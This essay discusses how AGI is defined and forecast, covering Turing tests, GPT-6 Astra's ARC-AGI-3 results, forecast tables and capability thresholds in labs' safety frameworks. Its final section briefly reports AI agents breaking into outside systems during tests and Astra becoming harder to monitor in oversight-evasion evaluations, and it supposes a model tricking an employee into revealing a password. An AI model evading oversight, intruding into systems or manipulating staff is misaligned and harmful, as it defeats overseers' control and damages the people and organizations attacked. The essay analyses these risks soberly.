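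One of their examples is a Turing test from March 2025, in which judges had to decide whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. This is impressive, but it is a strange way to reach human level, because judges who couldn't tell the difference would have chosen the model about as often as the people. GPT-4.5 was evidently better than real people at something that made it seem human, and that need not be general intelligence.

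Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, reached the opposite conclusion early the same year. His *Do we already have AGI?* compares four prominent definitions, including one from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

| Definition | Whom AI must match or beat | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" | The median skilled person | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
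| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities |
| Hinton | Humans | Nearly all cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI | Humans | Most economically valuable work |

Todd judged that no system met any of them. Models were still worse than almost all humans at managing tasks that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. They were also poor at navigating by sight, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. That list needs checking against newer models. In its page on *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, OpenAI claims a new high for using computers and web browsers.

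Todd prefers a comparison with skilled people because employers don't hire people at random. But a skilled person's ability also varies with the tools they have. As one of his readers points out, an expert is better at mathematics with a pencil than without one, and better still with mathematical software. Anyone who defines AGI by comparison with experts has to decide which tools the experts may use and how much time they get.

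These questions became harder to ignore in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the briefing on Astra with the phrase quoted in the headline. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

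The consultancy Forrester criticized both Huang and Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It found Huang's claim closer to marketing than measurement, but also accused independent critics of changing the standard for AGI. Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition described in section 2, but in this dispute he relied on ten requirements from a bet. According to Forrester, several of those requirements look more like superintelligence.

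Brockman had cited Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle test discussed in section 6. The foundation that runs the test defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By one measure, Astra was more efficient than this definition requires. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, with the software designed for it, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. These people came from a group of about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation had not chosen for skill at puzzles. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

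But efficiency depends on what one counts. That run cost $17,332, enough to pay for about 1,350 human attempts at single games at the foundation's basic rate. Measured by cost, Astra was not the more efficient learner, although the price of running a model tends to fall much faster than the price of an hour of human work.

ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It had already said, when it released the test, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and how efficiently a system adapts, but leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He suspects there will never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

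Companies also have reasons to want a generous definition. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that firms that had promised AGI within a few years would have enormous incentives to declare that a system qualified. This is a good reason to look at the definition and the tests before considering the announcement, though it isn't evidence against Brockman's opinion of Astra.

### How the definition moves the forecast

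The choice of definition can move the expected date by decades.

| Forecast | What AI has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI, July 2026 | In one system, handle school-leaving mathematics problems and learn to explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game in under 100 hours of play, among other things | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI, July 2026 | In one system, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, among other things | October 2032 |
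| AI researchers, 2023, high-level machine intelligence | Outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023, full automation of labour | Automate every occupation | 2116 |

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users. Its "weakly general" question requires a single system, not separate programs for each task cobbled together. The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or describe what it is doing in a game. The "general" question, which the prediction market Manifold reproduces, includes a Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine.

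The dates in the first and fourth rows are about 22 years apart, but the difference in wording doesn't explain the whole gap. The forecasters are different people, and even the same wording can produce different dates. Manifold's copy of the "general" question had an expected date of 2036, some years later than Metaculus's median. The experts' date may also be too late. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

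Comparisons within one group are easier to interpret. The forecasts for Metaculus's two questions are four years apart, and the two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the larger gap by saying that full automation requires firms to adopt the technology after it is invented. They also think the gap shows how much a question's framing affects the answer. They seem to be right about framing, because it is hard to see why machines that outperformed people at every task would need another 69 years to take over the last occupations.

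An older copy of the Metaculus page, from February 2025, shows how loosely these concepts fit together. The median forecasts were October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for general AI, and the expected time from weakly general AI to superintelligence was 42 months. Adding 42 months to October 2027 puts superintelligence in April 2031, more than a year before "general" AI. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, and different people may have answered each one. But someone who read only one of these dates would get a misleading idea of what forecasters expected.

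The date for weakly general AI also moved later, from October 2027 in that copy to August 2028 as of July 2026, even though models improved greatly in between. One possible reason is that somebody has to demonstrate a single system that meets all the conditions, and companies have little commercial reason to teach their best model to play a 1980s Atari game.

Some forecasts that seem to conflict are about different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widely available products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

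### What a strict definition is good for

Uneven abilities don't make every definition of AGI incoherent. Sarma and colleagues reply to the critics that AGI can be defined as performing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert. A system either meets that standard or doesn't, however uneven its abilities are. Like dominance, this definition requires a list of tasks but no single scale. It also requires someone to decide who counts as an expert.

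Progress towards such a standard is hard to judge, however. A system that beats experts in 80% of domains may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on how hard the remaining domains are. Suppose AI is ahead in eight domains out of ten and Epoch's index continues to rise by 15 points a year. AGI is four months away if AI will pass people in the last two domains after another 5 points, but four years away if one of them requires another 60. The count of eight out of ten is therefore of little use to people preparing for AGI.

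Todd argues that the standard still matters. AI that can do only some of what people do remains a tool that makes them more productive, but AI that can do almost everything could act on its own and would be more like adding workers. He thinks this could lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing control. He also worries that calling today's systems AGI encourages people to think AGI isn't a big deal.

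Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this. They call people a "moving target" because when machines take over some tasks, the price of those tasks falls and people move to others. This is a good objection to a threshold defined as "most economically valuable work". If machines did 90% of today's work, people could still move into the other 10%, and by Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument, those tasks might become very valuable. If machines could do *all* tasks better and more cheaply, people could move only to work that others want a human to do. The case for a threshold is therefore much stronger for "all" than for "most", though many definitions of AGI use "most".

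Todd would rather avoid the term. He lists more specific abilities that could transform the world, including automating AI research, doing most remote work, and making the chips and solar panels that AI needs. He gave AI about a 25% chance of being able to automate AI research before 2029, and thought this might happen before AI could do most other jobs.

### OpenAI's change of mind

In 2025 OpenAI, whose mission is to develop AGI that benefits everyone, gave up the idea of a single AGI moment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company said it had once expected its systems to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Instead of only practising for a sudden change, it could now, as The Decoder explained at the time, learn about safety from the systems people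 were already using.

In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI found the word "continuous" confusing and asked what OpenAI meant by it. The question is fair, since smooth progress can still be fast enough to leave little time to learn from one system before the next arrives.

An essay that OpenAI published in September 2026 predicts that the next few years will bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and systems that increasingly drive their own development. This doesn't contradict the 2025 statement, because a series can have large steps. But the larger the steps, the less developers can learn from one system about how to make the next one safe, and that learning was the main practical benefit of giving up the idea of a single moment.

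### A threshold for each dangerous ability

AI companies can take precautions without first settling what AGI is. Sarma and colleagues describe safety frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that require stronger protections when a model reaches a particular dangerous capability. A model could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion without being AGI under any definition.

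The clearest example so far is Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios, that rating means Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Those precautions made sense whether or not Astra was AGI. A finding about a specific ability can give people a reason to act, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an announcement of AGI does not.

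Anthropic's framework has treated the ability to do AI research autonomously as its own threshold. It makes sense to judge this separately from the ability to help make weapons, since a model might be excellent at improving training programs and of little use to someone trying to make a pathogen. The precautions would differ too, because restricting who can use a model helps against outside attackers but does little to slow a feedback loop inside the company that built it.

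In 2026 AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organizations during tests, causing harm without any general superiority over people.

Thresholds of this kind also have weaknesses. Terms such as "potentially" and "well-protected" require judgement, and the company that wants to sell the model usually makes that judgement. The thresholds also depend on tests that reveal what a model can do. Axios reports that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, a decline that OpenAI called serious.

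A list of thresholds also covers only the dangers that someone has thought of, and it can miss combinations. A model might fall just short of the limits for hacking and persuasion, yet be able to trick an employee into revealing a password and then do a lot of damage with it. A system that met the strict definition of AGI, matching experts at every task, would have the unlisted abilities too, so reaching that level would be a reason for caution even if no specific test had raised an alarm. But it would come far too late to serve as the only warning.

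Some decisions need earlier warning than others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security measures should respond to new capabilities, which can do harm before many people use them, while employment policy can respond to changes in the labour market. They also propose that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Researchers can test for that without agreeing on what counts as AGI.
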